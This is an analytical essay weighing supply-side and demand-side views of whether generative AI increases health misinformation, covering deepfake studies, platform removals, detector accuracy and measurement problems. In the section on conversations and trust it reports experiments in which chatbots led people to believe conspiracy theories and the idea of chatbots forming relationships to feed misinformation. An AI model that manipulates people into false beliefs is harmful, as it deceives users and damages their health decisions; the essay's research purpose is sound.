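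In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case of AI use in that year's elections collected by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of misinformation about the 2024 US election in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down footage, outnumbered AI-generated items seven to one. In *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* (2025), Wack, Walker and colleagues likewise found that only a fraction of political deepfakes online are deceptive.

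The 2025 paper and the deepfake analysis both rest on evidence from elections, not health. Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument may apply best to close, polarised races, where the parties already give voters all the misinformation they want. A woman newly diagnosed with lipedema has no partisan loyalty on the subject and may have read nothing about it. A few hundred dollars is also trivial for a presidential campaign, but a small remedy seller might never earn it back. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four financial scams in the *WIRED* collection, noting that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. A video of an AI-generated doctor selling a cream is more like those four cases than like the other 74.

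Election campaigners also have reputations to protect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a different paper from the DCWeekly study of the same title, found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious to limit legal trouble and damage to their reputations. A seller who hides behind an invented doctor has no reputation to lose, so the restraint seen in elections may not carry over to the sale of remedies.

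### How much misinformation there already was

Vaccine misinformation in English is clearly abundant. *Parental Online Information Access and Childhood Vaccination Decisions in North America*, a review of earlier research, describes an American study that classed 41% of the first 100 Google results as anti-vaccine. People also invent false claims quickly when the subject is new. *The COVID-19 Infodemic*, a study of Facebook in 2020, found that 45% of posts under the hashtag "vaccine development" were misinformation, when no COVID-19 vaccine yet existed. A campaign that used AI to write another thousand anti-vaccine articles would be adding to a supply that most readers never get through.

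Supply is more likely to be the limit for smaller subjects and in smaller languages. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies, and their reasoning implies that AI would matter wherever people want misinformation and can't find it. Suppose a Tagalog speaker with a rare skin disease finds three pages about it in her language, none of them selling anything. Nobody would have paid a writer for a fourth, but AI can write one for a few cents and add a doctor's face. The new Polish channels with AI-generated doctors suggest that sellers have noticed such gaps.

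Defenders of the demand-side view can reply that relatives, rumours and free translation software already served these audiences. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, found few AI deepfakes in Sudanese feeds compared with traditional disinformation, and argues that people's consumption habits are more worrying than the technology. The study is useful evidence from outside the wealthy democracies, but a feed full of ordinary political rumours may contain nothing about kidney disease, so it can't show whether health misinformation was scarce.

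A new outbreak can also create what researchers call a data void, where people want answers and no credible information exists. First Draft's *Why we need a Google Trends for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, TikTok* describes one from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people wanted to know how to treat the disease. Viral posts filled it with claims that garlic, alcohol or sunlight prevented infection, and *The COVID-19 Infodemic* reports that hundreds of Iranians died in March 2020 after drinking alcohol.

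Those deaths fit both views. People wanted answers badly enough to act on terrible ones, but other people supplied those answers within weeks and without AI. Simon and Altay accept that AI-made content could have a stronger effect in a data void, but they see no reason it would do better there than other content. However, a campaign with AI could publish in thirty languages on the first morning of a scare, when the fewest corrections would be available. Whether those hours matter depends on how quickly people would have started the same rumours themselves, and in 2020 people started them very quickly.

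The supply of reliable information matters as well as the demand for misinformation. *Dynamics and triggers of misinformation on vaccines* (Brugnoli, Delmastro and colleagues, 2025) tracked 682 Italian news sources on four social media platforms from 2016 to 2021. Before the pandemic, sources with a record of misinformation published 32% of the posts about vaccines and received 34% of the likes, comments and other interactions. Once reliable outlets began covering vaccines heavily, those shares fell to 11% and 10%. Anti-vaccine posts got the most engagement on vaccine safety, where reliable outlets had published too little in favour of vaccines, and the least on effectiveness, which reliable outlets had covered well.

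Some people who engaged with misinformation before 2020 may have wanted information about vaccine safety and found mostly one side. But the pandemic also brought in millions of new readers, who could have lowered the misinformation share even if the old audience had not changed its habits.

### How few people see it

The best health evidence that most people see little misinformation comes from *The sources and correlates of exposure to vaccine-related (mis)information online* (Guess, Nyhan and colleagues, 2020). The study linked surveys of 7,320 Americans, with their consent, to records of the web pages they opened on desktop and laptop computers between 2016 and 2019. The records covered an average of 27 days of browsing per survey response. In that time, 1.5% of respondents opened a vaccine-skeptical page, while 11.8% opened some other page about vaccines. Vaccine-skeptical pages got 7.5%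 of all views of vaccine pages, and one person opened 72 vaccine-skeptical pages.

Guess and colleagues estimate that 18.5% of Americans open at least one vaccine-skeptical page in a year. They extrapolated this figure from 1.5% by assuming that everyone was equally likely to open one in any given month. If the same people kept going back, as the 72 pages suggest, the true figure is lower and fits the demand-side view even better.

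In a newer study of health content in general, *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, Lyons, King and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing and YouTube viewing of 1,059 American adults for about four weeks in late 2023. Only 13% visited a low-credibility health site, according to MedBound Times' *Online Exposure to Medical Misinformation Concentrated Among Older Adults*, and those visits made up 3% of all health browsing. The top 10% of participants accounted for more than three quarters of the visits.

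About 10% of health views on YouTube went to low-credibility content, according to a summary of the paper. That share is higher than for websites, which readers usually have to click or type to reach. The difference would be expected if YouTube's recommendations show people things they didn't ask for. Older adults watched less on YouTube than younger ones, but a larger share of what they watched was low-credibility, according to HealthDay's *Exposure to low credibility health content limited but increases with age*. Many of the channels with AI-generated doctors target older adults.

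Neither study recorded what people saw in a Facebook or TikTok feed, which is the main weakness of the evidence for low exposure. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination got 54.9 million views on Facebook, and people who read it there without opening the article would not appear in browsing records. In Science Feedback's European samples, misinformation made up about a quarter of the TikTok content people saw on the subjects covered. The definitions differ, but that alone cannot explain a gap between 3% and 25%.

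Search also complicates the idea of demand. Someone who searches TikTok for "doctor advice" wants health information, not misinformation, but the platform chooses to include AI-generated videos in the results. Searching to check a false claim can also lead people to believe it. Tech Policy Press' *New research suggests online search can increase belief in misinformation* describes an experiment in which people rated false news articles and then searched online for evidence. Of those who had first rated an article as false, 17.6% believed it after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had first believed it switched the other way. Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* attributes such results to data voids, which are topics with little reliable information online. If AI-generated articles supporting an obscure claim fill its search results, they will mislead people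 who try to check it.

Those who think demand is the limit have two replies. Feeds are based on what users have watched before, so content that looks unrequested is often a response to earlier choices. People also ignore most of what a feed shows them. In *Seasonal Influenza Vaccination Uptake, Illness and Economic Burden, and Vaccine Information Exposure*, a 2026 survey of young adults in the San Francisco Bay Area, 89.9% said they had come across negative claims about flu vaccines at least rarely, but only 6.3% said that online information had changed their opinion. People are poor judges of what has influenced them, so the true share could well be higher. Taken at face value, the survey suggests that few people find such claims convincing, but also that most people see them, which undermines the demand-side premise that only a small minority does.

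Neither reply works well for advertising, because a remedy seller who buys views on Facebook gets them whether or not the viewers have ever shown interest in false cures. AI doesn't lower the price of reaching people, as Simon, Altay and Mercier rightly say, but a better video can make the advertisement profitable, as in the earlier $1,000 campaign example. Platform ranking matters in much the same way. *It's the Algorithm*, a large field study that compared ways of countering misinformation, concludes that research and platforms should focus less on informing users and more on changing the algorithms.

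### Whether the audience already agreed

The data in Guess and colleagues do not clearly support the claim Simon and Altay cite them for, that people with unfavourable views of vaccines are "much more likely" to visit vaccine-skeptical websites. Guess and colleagues had earlier measures of vaccine attitudes for 1,250 of their respondents, whom they split into three equal groups. In the least favourable group, 0.77% visited a vaccine-skeptical page, compared with 0.89% in the most favourable group. With about 417 people per group, that is three or four visitors in each.

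The groups differed much more in how many other vaccine pages they read. In the most favourable group, 19% opened an ordinary page about vaccines, compared with 8% in the least favourable. As a result, vaccine-skeptical pages made up more than 18% of the vaccine reading of people who disliked vaccines and only 2% for people who liked them. The 18% also depends on a handful of readers. At most, the study shows that people who distrust vaccines read less ordinary information about them. Guess and colleagues could not tell whether those people avoid it or people who favour vaccines look for it, and the study is too small to show whether people who distrust vaccines seek out vaccine-skeptical pages.

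Other health evidence supports the link between views and exposure. *Application of Vaccination Behavioural Models Based on Modified Proxy Measures*, a 2026 survey of patients, found that 20.6% of those who had decided against vaccination relied on sources such as forums and social media, compared with 7.4% of the vaccinated. HealthDay reports that, among the people Lyons and colleagues tracked, those who believed false health claims were more likely to see low-credibility content.

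A correlation between belief and exposure can't show which came first, because seeing false claims may lead people to believe them. Public Health Post's *Down the Misinformation Rabbit Hole* says that most of the older adults in Lyons and colleagues' study who reached low-credibility health sites did so by following one untrustworthy link after another. People who saw false political news were also more likely to come across false health claims. If one false item leads to the next, a campaign that gets a single item in front of someone may create demand for misinformation that wasn't there before.

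Simon and Altay answer that repetition has limited power outside the laboratory. They cite research in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less, and other work in which repetition had no effect when people distrusted the source. This evidence is persuasive for politics, where people know which side a speaker is on, but less so for a kidney stone remedy. Very few people wanted ivermectin for cancer until Mel Gibson recommended it on a podcast. Some of the patients who then asked for it probably already distrusted their oncologists and were open to unofficial cures, but the interview led them to want this particular one.

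### What happened when platforms cut the supply

If demand sets the limit, removing misinformation should have about as little effect as adding it, because people will find what they want elsewhere. Facebook and Twitter tried removing it during the pandemic.

In *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023) tracked 114 anti-vaccine pages and 92 anti-vaccine groups from November 2019 to February 2022. Facebook began removing false claims about vaccines in late 2020, and by the end of the study it had taken down 37 of the pages and 28 of the groups. The researchers projected the first year's trends to estimate what would have happened without the new rules, and compared the results with pro-vaccine pages and groups.

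Posts on the anti-vaccine pages fell to 49% of the projected level, and posts in the groups fell to 32%. Engagement on the pages was 27% below projection, which could easily be chance. But engagement in the groups was 33% above projection, so the average post there drew about four times as much engagement as expected. Links to alternative platforms such as Rumble and BitChute roughly tripled. A simulation matched the data best when it assumed that people whose pages disappeared moved to other pages and groups.

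This is the best evidence for the demand-side view in health. If losing two thirds of the posts didn't reduce engagement in the groups, extra posts seem unlikely to raise it. The result for the pages is much less certain, since the true change could be anything from a fall of 72% to a rise of 90%. Views may also have fallen even if engagement didn't, with committed members reacting more while casual readers saw less.

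Facebook's earlier rules seem to have worked better. In March 2019, it began ranking anti-vaccine pages and groups lower in feeds and search results. A study of 172 pages, which RT describes, found that likes on anti-vaccine pages fell moderately over the next six months. Both results would make sense if people can move to another page when posts are removed, while lower ranking hides anti-vaccine pages and groups from people who weren't looking for them. In that case, distribution would limit misinformation more than production or demand does.

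In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied more than 400 million tweets about vaccines from 6.7 million accounts, which they sorted into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. Twitter started to remove vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and in March 2021 it added a "five strikes" rule that could end in a ban.

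The most prominent American vaccine skeptics, the obvious targets of the rules, then produced a smaller share of vaccine tweets than their earlier trend predicted. Other skeptical communities grew by more than enough to make up the difference. The odds that a vaccine tweet came from the Canadian skeptics, or from a community of skeptical doctors, were about five times the projected level. The combined share of vaccine tweets from all the skeptical communities rose from about 25% before the rules to about 60% by the end of 2022. Their tweets also spread further, from roughly one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200.

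The rise to 60% probably overstates how much skeptical activity grew. People vaccinated in 2021 had less reason to keep tweeting about the vaccine, and as they left the conversation, the skeptics' share of it would have risen even if skeptics tweeted no more than before. The vaccine rollout and the attack on the US Capitol also happened in the same weeks as the new rules, which is one reason Broniatowski and colleagues avoid causal language. The study is stronger evidence that removing leading accounts didn't shrink the skeptics' share than that the removals made the problem worse.

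Both platforms had a large surplus of vaccine misinformation, so other accounts could quickly replace what the companies removed. The studies provide little evidence about subjects that only a few sellers cover. If Facebook removed the only two pages in Polish that promote a fake cure for glaucoma, their readers might have no other source for the claim.

### Conversations and borrowed trust

The demand-side argument treats AI-made misinformation as more of what people can already find, but a chatbot arguably offers something different because it can answer questions. A parent who has seen a hundred posts about vaccine injuries may still want to ask about her own child's egg allergy, and more posts won't meet that demand. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier left out the possibility that chatbots could form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation, calling it "entirely speculative".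 Experiments have since shown that chatbots can make people believe conspiracy theories.

In their 2025 response, Simon and Altay accept that language models are persuasive, but argue that they are no more so than the best existing messages, that reaching people this way costs more than ordinary campaigning, and that participants in experiments are paid to talk. They also expect people to distrust chatbots that contradict them, as conspiracy theorists already distrust Wikipedia. The HPV trial in which a government leaflet did as well as GPT-4o supports their claim about persuasiveness. It may be out of date, because the newer models in the conspiracy experiments are much better at promoting falsehoods than the ones Simon and Altay had seen, but their point about the cost of finding people willing to talk still holds.

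Simon and Altay's argument about trust is weaker. In *Generative AI and elections*, a shorter version of their 2025 paper, they write that the source of a video matters more than its quality, so a shaky phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary user. They add that AI can do little to make a source more trustworthy. That is true of an ordinary user who posts under their own name, but a seller who clones Hilary Jones takes over the trust that Jones built up in decades on television. If the source matters more than the quality, a cloned doctor is more useful to a seller than a better script. The trust may not last, since viewers who learn about such fakes could come to doubt all doctors on video, but that matters little to a seller who opens a new account every month.

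### Officials and celebrities

Much of the most effective health misinformation comes from famous people, and AI doesn't increase the number of famous people. *The Prevalence, Features, Influencing Factors, and Solutions for COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, a systematic review, found that anti-vaccine groups and well-known individuals produced most of the misinformation on social media, and that online celebrities tended to contribute more than others. The two clearest cases of changed behaviour in 2025, the fall in Tylenol orders and the rise in ivermectin prescriptions, both followed remarks by famous people.

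Politics offers a parallel. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who says that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the 2024 US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. The AI-generated Biden robocall that led the news that January cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make, but the pet story spread further without needing any such technology.

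A president already has a large audience, and AI would add little to his reach. The Twitter study examined what happened after Twitter removed 70,000 accounts, including Trump's, on 8 January 2021. Vaccine tweets from the community around him fell sharply and stayed below projection until Twitter restored his account in November 2022. Meanwhile, the share from two neighbouring communities, right-wing influencers and commentators, rose well above projection. An earlier study of the same removals found that they reduced misinformation on Twitter overall, so researchers still disagree about the net effect. If other people can take over a president's audience, individual prominent speakers matter less than they seem to. But the people who took over were influencers and commentators who already had followers, not new accounts.

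AI would add less to people's total exposure to health misinformation if most of that exposure came from prominent people. Suppose that 70 of every 100 views of false health claims go to clips of politicians, actors and well-known doctors, and 30 go to anonymous campaigns. If AI doubled the anonymous campaigns' views, the total would rise by only 30%. These shares are invented, because no study has measured how views of health misinformation divide between the two groups.

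AI can still help people who use a celebrity's fame. Software can cut, caption and translate clips of an interview like Gibson's within minutes of the broadcast. A seller can also make a deepfake of Gibson recommending a particular brand. When the clips are real, the demand comes from the interview itself and AI only helps the seller profit from it, so the uplift to the seller may be large and the additional harm to the public small.

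### What a tenfold increase would look like

The two views make different predictions about what happens if AI multiplies the supply of health misinformation by ten.

| What to measure | If demand is the limit | If supply was the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Total views of health misinformation | Rise slightly | Rise several times over |
| Views per item | Fall by almost nine tenths | Fall much less |
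| Views of human-made misinformation | Fall, as AI-made items replace it | Stay about the same |
| Who sees it | Mostly the same small group | Many people who rarely saw any before |
| Where views grow most | Nowhere in particular | Small languages, rare illnesses, new outbreaks |

The elasticity of views with respect to supply, *e*, is the percentage by which views change when the supply of misinformation rises by 1%. Ten times the supply multiplies views by 10 to the power *e*. If only demand limits views, *e* is 0 and views stay the same, whereas if only supply limits them, *e* is 1 and views rise tenfold. Most plausible values lie in between, and an *e* of 0.5 would roughly triple views.

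Simon and Altay report that a 1% increase in advertising spending raises sales by about 0.12% on average in the short term. If misinformation responded the same way, a tenfold increase in supply would raise views by about a third. The estimate comes from consumer brands, so it is only a loose guide. A one-third rise in views of flagged misinformation on Facebook in early 2021 would have increased the total fall in vaccination intentions by less than 1%, compared with 19% for a tenfold rise in views.

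The Facebook removals give a rough estimate of the elasticity, *e*, for health misinformation. On the anti-vaccine pages, posts fell by 51% and engagement by 27%, which gives an *e* of about 0.4. In the groups, engagement rose as posts fell, so *e* was below zero. The uncertainty range for the pages includes both 0 and 1, and the effect of reducing supply may not be a good guide to the effect of increasing it. Still, the result for the groups is hard to reconcile with the view that supply was the limit for vaccine misinformation in English.

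The Italian data show why a simple count over time can mislead. Posts about vaccines from questionable sources grew almost fivefold between the earlier period and the pandemic, from 7,567 to 36,980. Interactions with them grew about fivefold too, averaging 238 per post before and 246 after. That looks like an *e* of 1, as the supply-side view predicts. But the pandemic made people more interested in vaccines, and publishers responded to that interest, so demand may have driven both increases.

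Data on AI-made content are thinner and point in different directions. On X, AI-made posts received only about 3% of the views of misleading health posts, by a rough estimate from data ending in January 2025, so AI had not flooded the platform by then. On TikTok, misinformation rose during 2025 by about as much as the AI-made share, which fits the supply-side view, although a change over a few months in a sample from four countries could have other causes. AI videos also filled most of TikTok's top results for "health tips", but nobody recorded what they displaced.

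Lyons and colleagues' figures are a baseline for who sees misinformation because they date from late 2023, before AI-generated doctors became common on YouTube. If about 13% of adults still visit low-credibility health sites, and 10% of YouTube health views are still of low-credibility content, that would be substantial evidence for the demand-side view. The evidence would cover only Americans, most of whom could already find as much health misinformation in English as they wanted. No comparable record exists of what Polish or Tagalog speakers saw before the AI-generated doctors arrived.

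## Why observed effects are hard to attribute to AI

To measure whether AI-generated doctors changed what Polish speakers watch, a researcher would need a record of what people watched before such videos appeared. The researcher would also have to know which current videos are AI-generated, what people would have watched without them, and whether anything else changed in the meantime.

### Recognising AI-made content

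Chrysidis and colleagues tested how well three specialised detectors and three general-purpose AI models could tell AI images from real ones. From CONVEX, their collection of posts with Community Notes, they took the 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that they had classified as AI-generated, and added the same number of real photographs with false captions. The best system was right 70% of the time and the worst 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

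The systems also did worse on newer images. The table gives the share of AI images that four of them caught.

| System | Type | Early 2023 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | Specialised detector | 75% | 39% |
| BFree | Specialised detector | 71% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 | General AI model | 82% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | General AI model | 61% | 46% |

RINE's overall accuracy fell from 74% to 54%, and Gemma 3's from 75% to 65%. Both misclassified real photographs as AI-generated about as often as before, so most of the loss came from missed AI images.

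If a detector gets worse at catching AI images over time, it can hide growth in their use. Suppose AI images rise from 10% to 20% of the pictures in anti-vaccine posts between early 2023 and late 2025, and a researcher counts them with RINE, which mistakenly flags about 30% of real photographs. RINE would flag about 35% of the pictures in 2023, including 27 percentage points of false alarms, and about 32% in 2025, including 24 points of false alarms. The researcher would see a small fall even though the share of AI images had doubled.

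Researchers can correct for a detector's errors if they know how often it makes them:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of AI images caught − false-alarm rate)

For late 2025, this gives (31.8 − 30) / (39 − 30), or 20%, which is correct. But if the researcher believed the false-alarm rate was 31% instead of 30%, the answer would be 10%. The same one-point error in 2023 would have changed the answer only from 10% to 8%. As a detector's catch rate approaches its false-alarm rate, small errors in either rate cause large errors in the estimate.

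The benchmark's labels are also imperfect. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 9% of the AI labels on images were wrong, so even a perfect detector would have scored below 100%. Gemma 3 helped assign the labels, which may have inflated its score, although it could see the note and the post when labeling. People who write notes also increasingly ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. Grok accounted for 47% of the mentions of specific AI systems in the notes on images, and many notes linked to its replies. If Grok fails to recognize an AI-made image, the note writer may miss it too, and the image then never enters the sample as AI-made.

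General AI models sometimes spotted a fake because the scene was implausible. All three identified a fake picture of the pope with a rainbow flag that the specialised detectors missed. A doctor talking at a desk is a plausible scene, so AI-generated doctors may be harder to detect than these results suggest.

Labelling content when an AI tool creates it would remove some of the guesswork from attribution. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) discuss watermarks and cryptographic records of a file's origin in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. But people can remove or fake watermarks, and it would be hard to make users of freely downloadable models add them. Remedy sellers also have good reason to choose tools that don't label their output.

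Much content is also only partly AI-made, and CONVEX's three types (miscaptioned, edited and AI-generated) have no clear place for it. A video that puts a cloned voice over Professor Taylor-Robinson's real appearance in parliament could be classed as edited or AI-generated. A video of a real nurse reading out a script by ChatGPT fits none of the three, and the footage would not show that AI was used. A total of "AI-made misinformation" therefore depends on which partly AI-made content the researcher counts. It would be more useful to record which steps AI did (the script, the face, the voice or the translation) and to ask how the campaign would have done each step without it.

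### What nobody flagged

Most samples of AI-made misinformation start with something a user, fact-checker or company noticed. On X, AI-made videos wait longer for a first Community Note than miscaptioned videos do, and Chrysidis and colleagues found that they also attract fewer notes (1.61 per post against 1.85). The researchers could not include posts that X or the author had deleted before they collected the data, and those posts might have been among the worst.

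This kind of selection can distort comparisons of reach as well as counts. Suppose there are 100 AI-made posts and 100 human-made posts, and in each group 10 posts get a million views and 90 get 1,000. Users flag every popular post, but only 10% of the other AI-made posts and 20% of the other human-made ones, because AI-made posts are harder to recognise. The flagged sample then contains 19 AI-made posts with an average of about 527,000 views and 28 human-made posts with an average of about 358,000. The AI-made posts appear to get 47% more views, although AI had no effect on views.

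Nobody knows whether missing posts biased the Community Notes data, where AI-made posts had 40% more impressions before adjustment and 12% more after it. Adjusting for topic and followers doesn't correct for posts missing from the sample. A bias in the other direction is also possible. Raters reached a verdict on at least one note for 36% of the AI videos with notes and 30% of the miscaptioned ones, so a study that keeps only posts with approved notes will overrepresent AI videos.

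AI companies see a different selection of campaigns. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed research body based in Israel. OpenAI traced the AI-generated posts to the institute's website and the campaign's other channels. It could not have done this if the operators had written the posts themselves or run a model on their own computer. OpenAI's reports can therefore show how people misuse ChatGPT, but not what share of campaigns use AI or whether those campaigns do better than others.

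### The same item without AI

The Burke Institute is another case where we don't know what a campaign would have achieved without AI. Its operators had ChatGPT write posts and comments in English and told it to hide any sign that the writers were Russian. But most of the material that made the institute look respectable came from elsewhere. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copies of other people's work, some under the wrong author's name. A Cambridge University Press article about Pakistan appeared under the name of a professor at another university. The site also listed famous academics, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, as its experts.

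Other writing by the campaign's operators gives a rough idea of what they would have produced without ChatGPT. One article on the site called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because a translation program had left the Russian word for "traffic light" untranslated. A Telegram channel connected to the campaign promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". ChatGPT probably made the posts more fluent, and Brandt points out in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that language mistakes used to give such campaigns away. But copying articles and using stolen names did not require AI.

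In this case, what would have happened without AI hardly matters, because most posts had few views. AI's uplift to a campaign's persuasion can't be much larger than the campaign's whole effect, unless the campaign would have hurt its own cause without AI. But it matters a great deal for "Dr Huang's" kidney-stone video on Instagram. Anywhere from none to all of its 49 million views could be uplift, depending on what the owner would have done without AI, and we can't work out how many from the view count.

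Lai and colleagues recommend establishing a baseline, a measurement from before the technology arrived. They think this is easiest for fraud, because people were reporting their losses to the authorities long before generative AI. Baselines for influence campaigns are much poorer, since most of the research consists of separate case studies that nobody collected systematically. Health remedies fall somewhere in between. A regulator could count complaints about fake diabetes cures from 2018 onwards and see whether they rose after 2023. But people who believe in a remedy rarely complain about it, and a rise could also mean that complaining had become easier.

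### Changes that came at the same time

On 23 November 2022, Twitter (now X) announced the end of its policy against COVID-19 misinformation. OpenAI released ChatGPT a week later. Anyone who compares anti-vaccine posts on the platform before and after ChatGPT's release is therefore also measuring the effect of ending that policy.

*Auditing the impact of social media's policy shift on anti-vaccine discourse* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from the seven days before the announcement with those from the seven days after it. It used GPT-4o to classify 13,458 tweets as anti-vaccine, pro-vaccine, neutral or without a stance. The odds that a tweet was anti-vaccine rose by 60%, which corresponds to a rise from roughly 43% of the tweets to 55%. ChatGPT can explain very little of this rise, because it became available only on the last of the 14 days. A researcher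 who compared November 2022 with, say, January 2023 could easily have attributed the same rise to AI.

The policy may not have caused the rise either. During the same days, anti-vaccine campaigners were promoting *Died Suddenly*, a film that blames vaccines for unexplained deaths. One tweet asking Musk not to censor it had 605 retweets. Claims about health dangers rose from 32% to 47% of the anti-vaccine tweets, as one would expect from a popular film about deaths. Conspiracy theories, such as those about tracking chips, fell from 13% to 7%, although the end of moderation should have helped them too.

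The researchers tried to separate the effect of a few very popular posts by removing every tweet with 50 or more retweets. This removed 30 original tweets and their 5,407 retweets, or 40% of the data. The overall rise remained significant, but the rise among retweets did not. The rise among original tweets got larger, so more people also seem to have written their own anti-vaccine posts. Li and colleagues say their design can't establish cause. They had no comparison group unaffected by the policy change, and their statistical model's only explanatory variable was whether a tweet came before or after the announcement.

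The margin of error, from 50% to 72%, is also probably too narrow, because three quarters of the tweets were retweets, and 605 copies of one tweet are closer to one independent observation than to 605.

In later years too, American politics and the advice from health officials changed along with the technology. Patrick Jamieson, whose institute at the University of Pennsylvania runs regular health surveys, tells Medical Economics (2026) that the gap between Americans' confidence in federal health agencies and in their own healthcare providers doubled during 2025. If fewer parents have their children vaccinated in 2026, the possible causes include AI-generated doctors, lower trust in government, a president's remarks, new platform rules and fading memories of the last outbreak. Researchers could compare Tylenol orders for pregnant women with those for other women in the same emergency rooms,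 but there is no obvious group of people unaffected by generative AI to use for a similar comparison.

### Views, followers and doctors' impressions

Because effects are hard to measure, researchers often measure something easier, called a proxy, such as views, followers or likes. A large trial of honest vaccine advertising shows how badly these proxies can mislead. *Persuasive COVID-19 vaccination campaigns on Facebook and nationwide vaccination coverage* (Winters, Christie and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook campaigns run with UNICEF in Ukraine, India and Pakistan, using the messages that did best in earlier tests on users. The campaigns reached more than 110 million people and drew 2.9 million clicks.

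Official records showed no effect on vaccination in any of the three countries. In Ukraine, weekly uptake in regions that had the campaign was 0.93 times the level expected without it (uncertainty range 0.86 to 1.01). In India, it was 0.85 times the expected level (0.70 to 1.04). Winters and colleagues also cite an earlier Facebook campaign for the HPV vaccine in Philadelphia, which reached more than 155,000 people and led to two vaccinations.

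An anti-vaccine campaign might turn views into behaviour more easily, since it only asks people not to act. The UNICEF campaigns also came late, after the people most eager for the vaccine had received it. But if an anti-vaccine campaign had reached 110 million people, most commentators would have taken that number as proof of enormous harm.

Proxies further along the chain are better but still incomplete. *Digital Health Communication and Vaccine Confidence in Mexico* (2026) analysed five vaccine campaigns for which Meta had randomly chosen who saw the advertisements. The most successful one raised the share of people who remembered an advertisement by 11.6 percentage points. Belief that vaccination was important rose by 1.4 to 3.2 points in the three campaigns where it rose, and worries about side effects did not change significantly. A study that measured only memory would have found an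 effect several times larger than the effect on beliefs, and none of the campaigns measured vaccinations.

Doctors' observations are another proxy. In March 2026, the Physicians Foundation, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,002 US physicians, and 69% said misinformation had influenced their patients a moderate amount or a great deal over the past year, up from 61% in 2025. According to TechTarget's *Docs say medical misinformation is on the rise* (2026), 48% named social media as the biggest driver of misinformation and only 3% named AI chatbots.

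The survey doesn't support TechTarget's headline that AI isn't behind the rise. An AI-generated doctor on TikTok counts as social media, because social media is where people see misinformation and AI is one way of making it. A patient who wants to stop taking metformin will probably say "I saw a doctor on Facebook", and neither the patient nor the physician may know that AI made the video. The 3% is evidence that physicians blame chatbots much less than feeds, which fits how many more hours people spend on feeds, but it doesn't measure how much of what appears in the feeds is AI-made. When asked about AI's contribution, a third of the physicians said AI contributed frequently and another 49% said it sometimes did.

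The rise from 61% to 69% is probably too large to be chance, but it measures physicians' impressions. Those who have read a year of news stories about health misinformation may recognise it more often in patients who are no more misled than before. Physicians also see only people who come to the surgery. Nearly half (49%) said misinformation often leads patients to stop following a treatment, but they can't count patients who have given up on medicine altogether.

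### How many people a study needs

Even a study with reliable labels and a good comparison group can fail because the effect is too small to see. Suppose 70% of people normally get a vaccine and an AI campaign lowers that to 69.5% among those who see it. If researchers randomly assign people to two equal groups, they need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group, where p₁ is the vaccination rate without the campaign (0.70) and p₂ is the rate with it (0.695).

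The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect when there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The term in square brackets measures how much the two rates vary by chance, because some people in any group will get vaccinated and some won't, whatever they have seen. The main difficulty is that the bottom of the fraction is the effect size squared, so an effect one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people to detect.

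| Vaccination rate falls from 70% to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1,400 |
| 69% | 33,000 |
| 69.5% | 132,000 |
| 69.9% | 3.3 million |

Most real studies would need more than 132,000 people per group. If only one person in ten in the exposed group saw the campaign's posts, the average fall would shrink from 0.5 points to 0.05, and the study would need about 13 million people per group. If the researchers could assign only whole towns to groups, they would also need more people, because neighbours share clinics and local news, so their decisions are not independent.

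Uplift is even harder to detect because it is the difference between two small effects. Before generative AI, one false vaccine post lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by about 1.5 percentage points, which might mean a drop of about 0.75 points in the vaccination rate. If AI made the post 10% more persuasive, the uplift would be 0.075 points. Detecting it would take about 6 million people who saw the AI version and 6 million who saw the human one.

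Advertisers have the same problem with much better data. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The range of uncertainty for the return on spending was typically more than 100 percentage points wide. With a range from a 40% loss to a 60% profit, for example, an advertiser wouldn't know whether to continue. *Close Enough?* (2022) covers 1,673 randomised advertising trials, and most of the campaigns raised the share of people who responded by less than one percentage point. Firms struggle to measure effects of that size even with sales records for every customer, and a public health agency that has only vaccination totals will find it harder.

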